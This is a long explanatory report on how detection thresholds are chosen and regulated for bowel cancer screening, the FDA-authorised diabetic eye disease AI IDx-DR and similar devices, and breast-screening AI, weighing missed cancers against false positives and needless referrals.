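At a threshold of 120, the programme finds one cancer for every 12 or 13 people who attend follow-up. Lowering the threshold to 80 means 28,341 more people attend and 663 more cancers are found, or about 43 people for each extra cancer. It also leads to 31 more perforations, about one for every 21 extra cancers. Whoever decides whether to make the change should weigh the figure of 43 rather than the overall average at 80, which is 15 people per cancer.

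Some of the other 42 people still benefit from their colonoscopy. Whyte and Sun expect the lower threshold to reveal 2,017 more high-risk polyps, and if these count as successes, the programme has one extra success for about every 11 extra follow-ups. The number of false positives depends on what counts as disease, as it did with the radiologists' ratings of chest X-rays.

Much of the long-run benefit comes from removing polyps before they become cancers. After about 25 years, Whyte and Sun expect 867 fewer deaths a year at a threshold of 80 than at 120, and 3,706 fewer at 20. They are confident in their estimates of positive tests, follow-ups and injuries, but consider their estimates of cancers and deaths highly uncertain.

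### Why England is stopping at 80

Concern about false positives would not explain why England is stopping at 80. Lowering the threshold from 120 to 80 takes about 43 extra follow-ups per extra cancer found, while lowering it from 80 to 20 would take about 38. On these figures, anyone who thinks the first change is worthwhile should also want the second, unless there is some other obstacle.

The supply of colonoscopies limits how low the threshold can be set. At a threshold of 20, about 301,000 people a year would attend follow-up, nearly three times as many as at 80 and almost four times as many as at 120. NIHR Evidence's *New pathways could improve bowel screening programme* describes a separate modelling study, which estimated that a threshold of 120 misses 51% of bowel cancers and that 20 would find 82%. But it found 20 impractical because there are too few specialists to do the colonoscopies.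 Even the move to 80 has to be phased in so that screening centres can recruit staff.

Ministers accepted a recommendation to aim for a threshold of 20, but the threshold in use depends on how many specialists the NHS trains and employs.

Screening has to share those specialists with patients who have symptoms and with people who need regular checks after earlier polyps. Whyte and Sun point out that even at a threshold of 20, most bowel cancers would be found outside screening. They recommend comparing how often a colonoscopy finds cancer in each group, and how much net monetary benefit each additional colonoscopy brings. A very low screening threshold could do harm if it made patients with symptoms wait longer.

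A screening programme can also use extra colonoscopies to follow up younger people. From 2021 to 2025, England extended invitations to people in their fifties. In the Sheffield figures for a threshold of 120, about 14 people aged 50 to 59 attend follow-up for each cancer found, compared with 43 for each extra cancer found at the lower threshold. The 14 is probably too low, because Whyte and Sun had to apply detection rates from people aged 54 to 59 to the whole group. Still, extending the age range before lowering the threshold looks like a reasonable use of scarce colonoscopies.

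Persuading more people to take the test could be more efficient still. The UK National Screening Committee's *Wealth of evidence highlights the benefits of bowel cancer screening* (2025) estimates that if uptake rose to 67% in the most deprived groups, the programme would screen 160,000 more people, refer 3,170 of them and find about 255 more cancers, or one for every 12 referrals. Lowering the threshold to 80 takes about 56 extra referrals per extra cancer, including people who don't attend. But nobody can be sure of persuading 160,000 people, whereas changing the threshold reliably changes the number of referrals.

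A programme could also go beyond a single threshold and use the reading to decide how soon someone repeats the test or which investigation they have, as the study that NIHR Evidence describes suggests. Someone with a reading of 70, for example, might return after one year instead of two. In 2018 the committee wanted to explore this idea. Cancer Research UK's *Quality improvements and future optimisation of bowel cancer screening* describes a study the charity is funding on tailoring screening to each person's risk, which could include different thresholds for different groups.

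### The evidence below the threshold

The cancers that England's programme misses are hard to count because it offers colonoscopies only to people with readings above 120. Its records can't show how many people with readings of 50 or 100 had cancer at the time. *Screening for colorectal cancer* (Hol, Wilschut and colleagues, 2009) reports the same difficulty in an earlier Dutch trial, where sensitivity could not be measured directly because people who tested negative did not have a colonoscopy. The problem affects any AI system whose users check only the people it flags.

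To estimate how many cancers lower thresholds would find, Whyte and Sun used a 2014 English pilot that had followed up people with readings as low as 20. Of the 73 cancers it found, 65 were in people with readings of 40 or more, 44 at 60 or more, 40 at 100 or more and 36 at 150 or more. There were no counts for 80 or 120, so they interpolated between the neighbouring figures and got 42 and 38. They then scaled up the number of cancers found nationally in the same proportion.

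The 663 extra cancers that England expects to detect each year by moving the threshold to 80 are therefore based on a difference of only four cancers in the pilot, and that difference was itself interpolated. If it had been two, the same method would have predicted about 330 extra cancers, with 86 follow-ups for each. If it had been six, the method would have predicted about 990, with 29 follow-ups for each. Chance could easily have shifted the difference by two in either direction.

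Small numbers also explain the odd figure for 40 in the table. The number of follow-ups per extra cancer falls from 76 to 13 and then jumps to 93, although it would be expected to rise with each reduction in the threshold, as people at lower risk are brought in. The pilot found 21 cancers between 40 and 60 but only four between 60 and 100. It seems likely that chance put too many cancers in the first range and too few in the second, and that the true pattern is smoother. Taken literally, the figures make 40 a much better place to stop than 80, because going from 120 to 40 takes only 22 follow-ups per extra cancer. The comparison between 80 and 20 is more reliable, since it rests on 31 pilot cancers, but it is still rough.

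The best remedy would be to offer colonoscopies to some people below the threshold and count the cancers. Whyte and Sun would like to see an English study of this kind, which Professor Amanda Cross has proposed. The study would use already scarce colonoscopies, but a modest number might be worthwhile before the NHS commits to tens of thousands more every year.

In the meantime, Whyte and Sun plan to use data from Scotland, where people with readings between 80 and 120 already have follow-up. England's own rollout of the lower threshold will provide similar evidence. NHS England reports that eight services that adopted it early have found over 60 additional cancers and nearly 500 high-risk polyps. But none of this will show how many cancers there are among people with readings below 80.

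### The Dutch threshold

The Netherlands started with a much lower threshold and had to raise it within months. Its Health Council, which advises the health minister, had considered a threshold of 10 µg/g. According to Toes-Zoutendijk's doctoral thesis, the council recommended 15 because that would reduce false positives and demand for colonoscopies while missing few extra cancers. The minister adopted 15 in 2011, and the programme began in 2014.

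Based on pilot studies, the organisers of the Dutch programme expected 60% of people to take part and 6.4% of participants to test positive. Toes-Zoutendijk, van Leerdam and colleagues (2017) report in *Real-Time Monitoring of Results During First Year of Dutch Colorectal Cancer Screening* that 71% took part and that 10.6% tested positive in the first months. Only 42% of colonoscopies found cancer or an advanced polyp, not the expected 52%. The pilots had used another manufacturer's test, which may partly explain these differences. Slides by Heijnen and Lansdorp-Vogelaar (2014) put the number of colonoscopies needed that year at 64,000 instead of 28,000, partly because the programme had also invited 76-year-olds.

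Demand exceeded capacity, and waiting times grew. Analysts compared three ways to reduce demand: raising the threshold, postponing screening for some age groups, and not screening the oldest people. They found that raising the threshold would cause the fewest additional deaths. After consulting the organisations involved, the National Institute for Public Health and the Environment raised the threshold to 47 in mid-2014. The share of positive tests fell to 6.7%, and the share of colonoscopies that found cancer or an advanced polyp rose to 49%.

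Because the programme had used two thresholds in one year, researchers could later measure how the change affected detection. In *The second round of the Dutch colorectal cancer screening program*, Kooyker, Toes-Zoutendijk and colleagues (2020) followed participants through their next test two years later, when the threshold was 47 for everyone. Over both rounds, the programme found cancer or an advanced polyp in 52.6 of every 1,000 people who had started at 15 and 45.6 of every 1,000 who had started at 47. For cancer alone, the figures were 7.5 and 6.9, a difference that could be due to chance.

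Kooyker and colleagues also followed people whose first reading was between 15 and 46 and who had no colonoscopy because of the higher threshold. At the next test, 23% of them were positive, and the programme found cancer or an advanced polyp in 12%. Repeating the test therefore catches some of what a high threshold misses, though up to two years late. Dutch researchers can find other misses through the national cancer registry. In *Factors associated with interval colorectal cancer after negative FIT*, they linked the registry to screening records to identify people diagnosed with cancer after a negative test.

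The Dutch authorities changed their threshold in about six months, while England will have taken almost ten years to complete its first reduction. The comparison is a little unfair, because raising a threshold immediately reduces the number of colonoscopies needed, and lowering one means hiring people to do more of them. But the Dutch programme had also set out its expected results in advance and received new figures every week, so its managers could quickly see that something was wrong.

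### A public number and a slow one

The British arrangements have strengths. Anyone can look up the threshold, the estimated effects of five alternatives, and who recommended or accepted the target of 20, so people who disagree know whom to lobby. In April 2026, Bowel Cancer UK took its complaints about Northern Ireland's threshold and starting age of 60 to the Northern Ireland Assembly. In September, the health minister, Robbie Butler, announced that screening would start at 50 by 2031, with the expansion phased to keep demand manageable. 4ni's report, *Northern Ireland To Expand Bowel Cancer Screening To Ages 50–74 By 2031* (2026), mentions no change to the threshold.

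NHS England was less open about choosing 80 than the committee was about choosing 20. It described the move as in line with the committee's recommendations, although the committee's target is 20. It did not explain in its announcement why it had picked 80 instead of 100 or 60, which Whyte and Sun had also modelled. Two plausible reasons are the number of colonoscopies and a wish to match Scotland and Wales.

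The delay is harder to defend. Some of it has good explanations, such as the extension to younger people and the suspension of screening during the pandemic. But the recommendation to act "when capacity allows" set no deadline, and it did not say how many colonoscopies the NHS should add or by when. There is still no published date for reaching 20. The committee's page, *Bowel cancer*, still gives 2018 as the date of its last full review and 2023 to 2024 as the estimate for the next. Starting later delays the benefit, but one can't simply multiply the 867 deaths by the years of delay, because that figure is for a programme that has run at 80 for decades.

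Someone's chance of a colonoscopy depends on where they live. A reading of 100 leads to further tests in Glasgow or Cardiff but not in Belfast, though it is just as worrying there. Within England, the threshold will vary by area until the rollout is complete. United Lincolnshire Hospitals' *Changes to bowel cancer screening home-testing to start in April 2026* (2026) announced that Lincolnshire would be among the first to switch. These differences have helped researchers, who can use Scottish results to estimate what England is missing. They may also be unavoidable for a while if some places have fewer specialists.

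## An FDA-authorised test for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensing layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, makes more than 24,000 people in the United States lose vision each year, according to *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018). Treatment works best when doctors find the disease early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as they should.

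IDx-DR is an AI system that looks for diabetic eye disease in primary care practices. Staff take two photographs of each eye, and the software analyses them in seconds, without an eye specialist checking the result. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorised it as the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. The FDA had expedited its review (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

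In UK bowel screening, public bodies choose the threshold. For IDx-DR, the manufacturer chose it, and the FDA judged the error rates that resulted.

### A locked threshold

A clinic that uses IDx-DR gets one of three results. If the software detects more than mild retinopathy, the clinic should refer the patient to an eye specialist. If it doesn't, the patient should come back for another test in 12 months. The third result is that the photographs aren't good enough to analyse. The clinic doesn't receive a score and can't adjust the threshold, but a doctor who is worried about a patient despite a negative result can still make a referral.

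The manufacturer, IDx, set the threshold before the trial that led to authorisation. Abràmoff and colleagues do not give its value or explain how the company chose it. An outside firm kept the system locked throughout the trial and withheld the images and results from IDx. Without this precaution, a company could use the results to pick a threshold that happened to work well for those patients, then sell a system that does worse on others.

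The trial also had to measure the error rates again, because they can change a lot between the laboratory and the clinic. An almost identical version of IDx-DR had found 97% of cases in a laboratory dataset, about ten percentage points more than in the trial. The trial was harder partly because IDx-DR used photographs taken by clinic staff after four hours of training, while professional photographers took the reference images, which covered more than twice as much of the retina.

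Similarly, the Korean manufacturer VUNO set its software's threshold to detect 99% of cases of diabetic retinopathy, but Baek, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening*, found that it detected 93.1% of cases in new images from a Seoul hospital. A regulator who approved a threshold from laboratory results alone could therefore see many more missed cases than expected.

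### The targets and the null hypotheses

The IDx-DR trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy at ten primary care practices in 2017. IDx paid for the trial, and the researchers designed it with advice from the FDA on the endpoints and statistics. Some of the researchers had a financial interest in the outcome, including Abràmoff, who was a shareholder, director and employee of IDx.

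The researchers specified two values for sensitivity, 75% and 85%, and two for specificity, 77.5% and 82.5%. The lower value in each pair was the null hypothesis, which the trial had to rule out. To pass on sensitivity, IDx-DR had to score high enough that a system with a true sensitivity of 75% would have at most a 2.5% chance of scoring at least as high. It also had to pass the equivalent test for specificity.

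The researchers used the higher values, which were the targets, to calculate how many patients the trial needed. If the true sensitivity was 85%, a trial with 149 people with the disease would have about an 85% chance of ruling out a sensitivity of 75%.

Abràmoff and colleagues report that IDx-DR exceeded the targets. The FDA called these targets "performance thresholds" in its decision summary, which the medical software consultancy Innolitics reproduces in *IDx-DR*. But to succeed formally, the trial only had to rule out the lower values. Finding roughly 161 of the 198 cases that the researchers eventually analysed, or 81%, would have been enough. The lower values were therefore the trial's real performance floors, although the FDA might have hesitated to authorise a system that only just cleared them.

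To see what these percentages mean for patients, suppose 200 of 1,000 people with diabetes have more than mild retinopathy. That rate is close to the 97 in 500 among participants the researchers recruited without seeking out high-risk patients.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases missed | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null hypotheses | 75% | 77.5% | 50 | 180 |
| Targets | 85% | 82.5% | 30 | 140 |
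| Trial result | 87.2% | 90.7% | 26 | 74 |

### What the trial found

The researchers could fully analyse 819 participants. IDx-DR found 173 of the 198 who had more than mild retinopathy and wrongly flagged 65 of the 621 who did not, giving a sensitivity of 87.4% and a specificity of 89.5%. The official figures of 87.2% and 90.7% come from a statistical model. Partway through the trial, the researchers began seeking people with poorly controlled blood sugar to make sure they had enough cases. They corrected the specificity for this enrichment because such people may not be typical of patients without the disease.

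The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is 81.8% to 91.2%. The trial therefore gives strong evidence that the true sensitivity is above 75%, but doesn't rule out a value slightly below 85%.

Most of the missed cases were less serious ones. The reference photographs showed sight-threatening disease in 38 participants, and IDx-DR flagged 37 of them. When the researchers also used a scan that shows swelling in the retina, they found 51 such participants, of whom IDx-DR had flagged 47. As with the chest X-rays, sensitivity depends on what counts as disease. Here, the cutoff at least follows professional guidance, under which people with mild retinopathy need only a yearly check.

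Another 73 people completed the trial but could not be fully analysed. For 40 of them, the experts had no complete reading to compare with IDx-DR's result. Abràmoff and colleagues calculated that if IDx-DR had been wrong about all of these people, sensitivity would have fallen to 80.7% and specificity to 89.8%. (The FDA's summary gives the same percentages but describes 35 people, all assumed to have the disease.) A sensitivity of 80.7% is below the target, but its confidence interval starts at 76.7%, so IDx-DR would still have passed the formal test.

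IDx-DR could not use the photographs of the other 33 people, ten of whom had the disease. The trial did not count these ten as misses, which is reasonable as long as clinics follow the instructions to retest or refer anyone without a result. A clinic that sent such patients home would miss more cases than the official sensitivity suggests.

### Weighing a miss against a needless referral

Abràmoff and colleagues treat sensitivity as a matter of patient safety, because the system is mainly meant to find people who need further evaluation. A false positive leads to a needless referral, but they argue it won't lead to needless treatment, because an eye specialist will examine the patient first. The FDA similarly considered false negatives the main risk and thought false positives posed no significant risk, since people with diabetes should have a yearly eye examination anyway.

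If false positives do so little harm, it is odd that the two targets were so close. IDx-DR also beat its specificity target by about eight percentage points but its sensitivity target by only two. In the example of 1,000 patients, IDx could have lowered the threshold and accepted about 66 more false positives before specificity fell to 82.5%, which might have found more cases. The published results cover only one threshold, so they don't show how many more.

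VUNO's higher target of 99% shows that companies can agree misses are worse than false positives and still choose very different numbers. How the systems are used may explain part of the difference. In the Seoul study, Baek and colleagues combined the AI's result with a specialist's reading and used a second specialist to settle disagreements. This corrected at least 90% of the AI's false positives for diabetic retinopathy. In primary care, a false positive can send someone to an eye specialist unnecessarily.

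There is also a good case for accepting some misses. Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists found only 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases identified by the same kind of expert reading. Many of the patients IDx-DR is meant for would otherwise have no eye examination.

The FDA's own case for tolerating misses is weaker where it relies on yearly eye examinations to catch some of them. One of the main reasons for having IDx-DR is that so many patients skip those examinations, and a negative result could even make some people less likely to go. The agency also pointed out that the disease usually progresses slowly, so a later test may catch what the first one missed. That seems right, provided that patients come back.

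### How public are the reasons for 85%?

The trial paper and the FDA's summary both briefly explain that the targets reflect "anticipated enrollment numbers" and prespecified regulatory requirements.

Enrolment matters because a trial needs more patients to rule out a sensitivity closer to the expected one. By the researchers' method, it takes 149 people with the disease to distinguish a sensitivity of 85% from one of 75%, and about 530 to distinguish it from 80%. Limiting the cost of a trial is sensible, especially if a long delay would leave patients without a useful test. But the difficulty of recruiting patients can then influence how many misses a regulator is prepared to risk.

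The reference to regulatory requirements is less informative. The FDA's summary does not explain why the target was 85% rather than 80% or 95%. It also does not compare the effects of different targets, which the Sheffield model did for bowel screening. The company's application contained no specific information on patients' perspectives, so there is little sign that people with diabetes influenced the target.

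The process was still fairly open by the standards of commercial AI. An outside firm made it hard for the company to adjust the system to fit the data. Anyone can read the trial protocol, the targets and the results to check whether IDx-DR met its targets, but they would struggle to find out why those were the right targets.

### A regulation without a minimum

IDx-DR was a new type of device, so the FDA reviewed it through De Novo classification. The review created a category, "retinal diagnostic software device", with its own regulation, 21 CFR 886.1100. Manufacturers in this category must test sensitivity and specificity under the expected conditions of use, along with the share of positive results that are correct and the share of negative results that are correct. They must calculate confidence intervals and summarise the system's performance in the labelling. The regulation does not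 set a minimum for any of these measures.

A later manufacturer can use a simpler route, called a 510(k), by showing that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. AEYE Health did this with AEYE-DS, which also tests for more than mild diabetic retinopathy. The FDA cleared it on 10 November 2022, according to the agency's *510(k) Premarket Notification* database.

The company's summary, reproduced by Innolitics, gives considerably stricter goals than those in the IDx-DR trial. The lower end of the confidence interval had to be at least 82% for sensitivity and 87% for specificity, compared with IDx-DR's null hypotheses of 75% and 77.5%. IDx-DR would have narrowly missed the sensitivity goal, because its interval started at 81.8%.

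AEYE Health tested its system with one and with two photographs of each eye. The trial included 57 people with the disease and 405 without it.

| AEYE-DS | Cases found | False positives | Lower end for sensitivity (goal 82%) | Lower end for specificity (goal 87%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph per eye | 53 of 57 | 35 of 405 | 83.3% | 88.2% |
| Two photographs per eye | 54 of 57 | 46 of 405 | 85.6% | 85.2% |

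The version with one photograph was the main test, and it passed. The version with two missed its specificity goal. AEYE Health argued that this was acceptable because sensitivity was even higher, and that the burden of a few more referrals is "not too high and does not involve any risks". It also said the system would not miss people with the disease, although this version had missed three of the 57. The FDA cleared the device with instructions that allow either version.

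Using two photographs instead of one found one more case and produced 11 more false positives. The extra case could easily be due to chance. But if we take the figures at face value, the second photograph is worth using only if a miss is at least 11 times as bad as a needless referral. It may well be, but the company didn't give a ratio, and it made the argument after seeing the results. Patients are less protected if a company can explain away a missed goal afterwards than if it has to meet the goal.

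AEYE-DS also gives clinics some of the choice that IDx-DR does not. A clinic can take two photographs of each eye if it mainly worries about missing disease, or just one if it has a long waiting list for specialists. AEYE Health presents this choice mainly as a convenience, and expects most clinics to take one photograph because it is quicker.

### A threshold the doctor can change

The FDA does not always require a locked threshold. In November 2022, it cleared software from Avenda Health that helps doctors plan biopsies and treatment for prostate cancer. According to the description reproduced by Innolitics, the software estimates the probability of significant cancer at each point in the prostate of a patient whose biopsy has confirmed cancer. The doctor chooses a threshold, and the software uses it to draw a boundary around the tumour. It then gives a confidence score for whether the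 boundary contains all the significant cancer, based on past cases in which the cancer's true extent was known.

A lower threshold gives a larger boundary, which is less likely to leave cancer outside but includes more healthy tissue. In a study that compared the boundaries with prostates examined after surgery, average sensitivity was 97.4% for doctors using the software and 38.2% for standard care. Specificity with the software was 72.1%.

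It makes sense to let the doctor choose here. They are trained in treating cancer, are planning for one patient, and can ask how that patient feels about the risk of side effects. The confidence score shows immediately how a new threshold affects the chance of leaving cancer behind, though the doctor still has to judge how much healthy tissue to include. A primary care clinic using IDx-DR has no comparable information, so if it could move the threshold, its staff would have to guess how the change would affect missed cases and referrals.

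A manufacturer could offer clinics two or three tested settings and publish the error rates for each. Clinics whose patients rarely come back for a second test could then choose a more sensitive setting. This would require a larger trial or a careful analysis of stored images, and some clinics might choose badly. But it would let clinics account for local conditions that neither IDx nor the FDA can know.

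### Changing a threshold after authorisation

Under 21 CFR 886.1100, the manufacturer must have a protocol that describes the level of technical change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If a change exceeds that level, the company must submit a new 510(k) before selling the modified version. The FDA's summary for IDx-DR does not give the level, but the FDA was concerned about changes to the algorithm that would alter false positive or false negative results. Changing the operating threshold alters these results, so any sizeable change to it would presumably need a new submission.

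The manufacturer, by then called Digital Diagnostics, went through this process when it replaced the part of the software that judges image quality. Innolitics' *IDx-DR v2.3* records that the FDA cleared the new version in June 2022. The company tested this version on stored images from the 2017 trial and did not have to run another trial with new patients. Sensitivity was 87.7% and specificity was 90.1%, almost the same as before. The share of patients who got a result fell slightly, from 96.4% to 95.2%.

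A company could test a new diagnostic threshold on stored images in the same way, at much lower cost than a new trial. But if it tries many thresholds on the same images, it may end up with one that suits those images unusually well. Withholding some images until a final test would help.

Manufacturers of AI devices can get the FDA's permission for changes in advance by including a predetermined change control plan in their application. The FDA published its first draft guidance on these plans in 2023. Its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends three parts: a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. The current version of the guidance,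 published under the same title in August 2025, keeps this structure. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that it also explains when a change still needs a new submission.

In principle, such a plan could cover local recalibration. For example, a manufacturer might want to lower the threshold at any clinic where sensitivity is below 85%. Its plan could specify how many local images experts must grade first, how far the threshold may move, and how many extra referrals would be acceptable. The FDA would then approve a rule for setting thresholds, which seems more useful than a single threshold if patients and cameras vary between clinics. The clinic would still depend on the manufacturer to propose the plan and carry it out.

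The FDA's broader draft guidance on AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), covers labelling, testing, monitoring after sale and what manufacturers should tell the public. It includes an example of a model card, a short summary of how a model works and performs. A model card would be a good place for a manufacturer to explain how it chose its threshold and how other thresholds would have performed.

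That guidance is still a draft. It was on the FDA's lower-priority list for fiscal year 2026, and in October 2026 the agency made finishing it a top priority for the following 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). Even the final version will mostly be recommendations, because FDA guidance does not normally create legal duties.

In August 2026, the FDA (2026) also asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the agency's idea of assessing risk by how independently a device acts and how serious the consequences of an incorrect output would be. For a device like IDx-DR, those consequences need to be assessed separately for missed cases and needless referrals.

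## Breast-screening AI and the vendor's threshold

Breast screening programmes take X-ray images, called mammograms, of women who have no symptoms. In European programmes, two people normally read each woman's mammograms and decide whether to call her back for more tests. A programme's recall rate is the share of screened women it calls back. Most women who are called back turn out not to have cancer. Doctors often diagnose the cancers a programme misses before the woman's next screening, and these are called interval cancers.

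The UK has 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needs, according to *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026). Several vendors sell AI that could take over some of the reading. The AI scores each woman's images, and the vendor often supplies the threshold at which the AI advises a recall. A clinic that uses IDx-DR has to take the manufacturer's threshold on trust, but a screening programme has years of records on which to test whether the vendor's threshold meets its own recall standards.

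### Recalling half the women in Grampian

De Vries, Colosimo and colleagues ran such a test in the Grampian region of Scotland (*Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, 2023). They used Mia, a commercial AI system from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on 55,916 screens from 2016 to 2019. The screening programme had already made its decisions about these women, so the AI didn't affect their care.

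Mia gives a score from 0 to 1, and the vendor's preset threshold was 0.1117. The area under the ROC curve was 0.95, so the AI was very good at ranking women by risk. But at the preset threshold it would have recalled 47.7% of them, compared with the 5.0% the programme had recalled.

These results are compatible because the area under the curve depends only on the order of the scores. If a new X-ray machine raises everyone's score, the order can stay the same while far more women cross the threshold. Something like this probably happened in Grampian. The vendor had calibrated Mia on several machines, including an older Hologic model, but had not evaluated it on the Hologic Selenia Dimensions machines that Grampian used.

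The researchers gave the vendor a sample of Grampian's screens with known outcomes, and the vendor calculated a new threshold of 0.2938. This exposed a second problem, which was that on four of the five machines the AI's recall rate jumped at some point and stayed high. The researchers found from technical data stored with the images that each jump followed a software upgrade on the X-ray machine. The AI's monthly recall rate was between 8.3% and 13.2% before the upgrade and between 23.8% and 38.6% afterwards. The AI had not changed, and the human readers did no worse after the upgrade, so a programme that monitored only its staff would have missed the problem.

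The vendor then calculated one threshold for the old software (0.2712) and one for the new (0.4319). The table shows the results for 45,444 screens that the vendor had not used to set the thresholds. The programme had found cancer in 303 of the women who had these screens.

| | Cancers flagged | Sensitivity | Specificity | Women recalled | Recall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI, preset threshold | 298 | 98.3% | 52.1% | 21,929 | 48.3% |
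| AI, new thresholds | 277 | 91.4% | 87.6% | 5,896 | 13.0% |
| First human reader | 261 | 86.1% | 95.2% | 2,446 | 5.4% |

At the preset threshold, the AI flags 21 more cancers than at the new thresholds, but it also produces 16,012 more false positives, or about 762 for each extra cancer. Few people would accept that. The choice between the AI at the new thresholds and the human reader is harder, because the AI flags 16 more cancers than the reader and produces 3,434 more false positives, or about 215 for each extra cancer.

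That comparison somewhat understates the AI's performance, because it counts only cancers the programme found. The AI also flagged 47 of the 138 women who later had interval cancers. If recall would have led to a diagnosis for all 47, and the first reader had flagged none of them, the figure would drop from 215 to about 54. The true figure is probably higher than 54, since at least 17 of the 47 had no tumour that experts could see on the original mammogram.

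### How the vendor chose the new thresholds

The UK considers a recall rate below 9% acceptable. This limit applies to a programme's final decisions, after two readers have looked at the images and a further review, called arbitration, has settled any disagreement. An AI that flags 13% of women could therefore still be one of the two readers, and the vendor recommends using Mia together with people. Even then, the preset threshold would have been unworkable, because the AI would have disagreed with the first reader about at least 42% of women, and each of those cases would have needed arbitration.

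The vendor's formula for the new thresholds didn't include the 9% limit. It picked the threshold that minimises

|TPR − 1 + FPR|,

where TPR is sensitivity and FPR is the false positive rate. Since FPR is 1 minus specificity, this is just the gap between sensitivity and specificity. The Grampian study describes the rule as maximising both, but what it does is make them equal.

Setting the threshold so that sensitivity equals specificity is another rule that looks neutral. Hardly any screened women have cancer, so the recall rate is close to 1 minus specificity. Under this rule, an AI needs about 91% on both measures to keep its recall rate below 9%. Mia was not quite that accurate, and its recall rate was 13%. There is no reason to think 13% is the right share of women to recall just because the rule produces it. Grampian could have asked the vendor for the highest sensitivity available at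 a recall rate of 9%, or 6%, and the vendor could have worked out the threshold from the same data.

The Grampian researchers doubted that it would work to let screening centres adjust the threshold themselves, because many would struggle to collect enough data or would lack the technical skill. Grampian's own experience supports the concern about data. Even with three years of records, it had so few cancers from after the software upgrade that it had to send the vendor 35 more cases to make the second threshold less sensitive to chance. The researchers suggest a national framework, with representative national data, to help set thresholds and quality standards.

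A national body would have more data, and it could decide openly how many false positives to accept for each extra cancer detected. But a single national threshold would have failed in Grampian, where the right threshold depended on the software version. It would make more sense to set the intended error rates nationally and then recalibrate the threshold locally to achieve them on each type of machine.

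### One score, three machines

The best threshold can vary widely between mammography machines. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran another commercial product, iCAD's ProFound AI, which gives scores up to 100, on 22,673 mammograms from the Swiss canton of St. Gallen. The programme used machines from Siemens, GE and Philips. By Youden's index, the best single threshold for all the machines was 23, but the best threshold was 37 for Siemens machines, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips.

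| | Flagged, single threshold | Flagged, own threshold | Sensitivity, single threshold | Sensitivity, own threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 23.5% | 12.9% | 90.5% | 87.8% |
| GE | 22.7% | 17.2% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Philips | 5.0% | 8.4% | 65.7% | 77.1% |
| All | 18.6% | 12.7% | 83.8% | 85.4% |

With a single threshold, the AI would have missed 12 of the 35 cancers on Philips images and 7 of the 74 on Siemens images. The chance that the AI missed a woman's cancer would have depended on which machine her screening site had bought. Separate thresholds cut the number of flagged mammograms by almost a third and slightly raised overall sensitivity.

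The new thresholds did not solve the problem on the Philips machine, where the AI still missed eight of the 35 cancers. A new threshold can correct scores that are all too low, but it cannot make the AI better at telling cancers from healthy tissue. An iCAD executive told the researchers that the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, which may explain the problem. Blum and colleagues think a programme may have to stop using AI on some machines. The product was licensed for all three machines, and neither the programme nor its radiologists knew at first that the scores differed between them.

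Separate thresholds also have a practical drawback. Radiologists often read images from several machines in one session. Among cancers the programme found, the median score was 28 on Philips machines and 75 on Siemens machines. A radiologist used to Siemens scores could easily dismiss a Philips score of 28.

The exact thresholds are uncertain because the researchers had 130 cancers in total and tested the thresholds on the same images they had used to choose them. Youden's index also weights a miss about 158 times as heavily as a false positive on the Siemens machine and 244 times as heavily on the GE machine. Part of the gap between 37 and 30 may therefore come from the rule and from chance rather than from the machines.

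Google's mammography AI and Mia have both had trouble with the same model of Hologic machine, the Selenia Dimensions. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google's AI recalled 10.9% of women imaged on the Selenia Dimensions and 6.3% of those imaged on an older Hologic machine.

### Recalibrating a live system

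Kelly and colleagues gave each screening service its own threshold, based on that service's past data. This worked fairly well on images from five English services, mostly from 2015 and 2016. The AI's recall rate was 6.5%, against 5.5% for the first human reader, and it flagged more cancers. From November 2023, they ran the AI alongside normal care at two London services, without letting it influence decisions. Within about two weeks it was flagging 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first readers.

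The thresholds were based on data about eight years old. Services had since bought new machines and human readers had become more specific, so a locally calibrated threshold evidently goes out of date.

Under the team's rule, the AI's recall rate should be at most two percentage points above the first reader's, and arbitrations should stay below 2.5 times the usual number. After the team changed the thresholds, the AI recalled 6.7% at the first service, which just met the recall target, but 10.0% at the second, where the target was also 6.7%. The authors include Google staff and NHS clinicians, and two members of a patient group sat on the steering committee.

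A recall target is convenient because recall rates show right away when an AI raises too many false alarms. But it takes years to learn which of the women it cleared had cancer.

Grampian tried Mia again in 2023, this time as part of real care. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports on 10,889 women in this study, called GEMINI. Two people read the images as usual. If they cleared a woman whom the AI had flagged for recall, senior readers reviewed her images. They did this for 1,345 women, recalled 55 and found 11 cancers that the programme would otherwise have missed.

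The vendor supplied several preset thresholds, tuned on Grampian's earlier data. A stricter one would have led to 896 reviews, 45 recalls and ten detected cancers. The lower threshold took 449 more reviews and ten more recalls to find one more cancer. About 90% of the reviews took a minute or less, so the extra reviews seem a good use of time, though a difference of one cancer could be due to chance.

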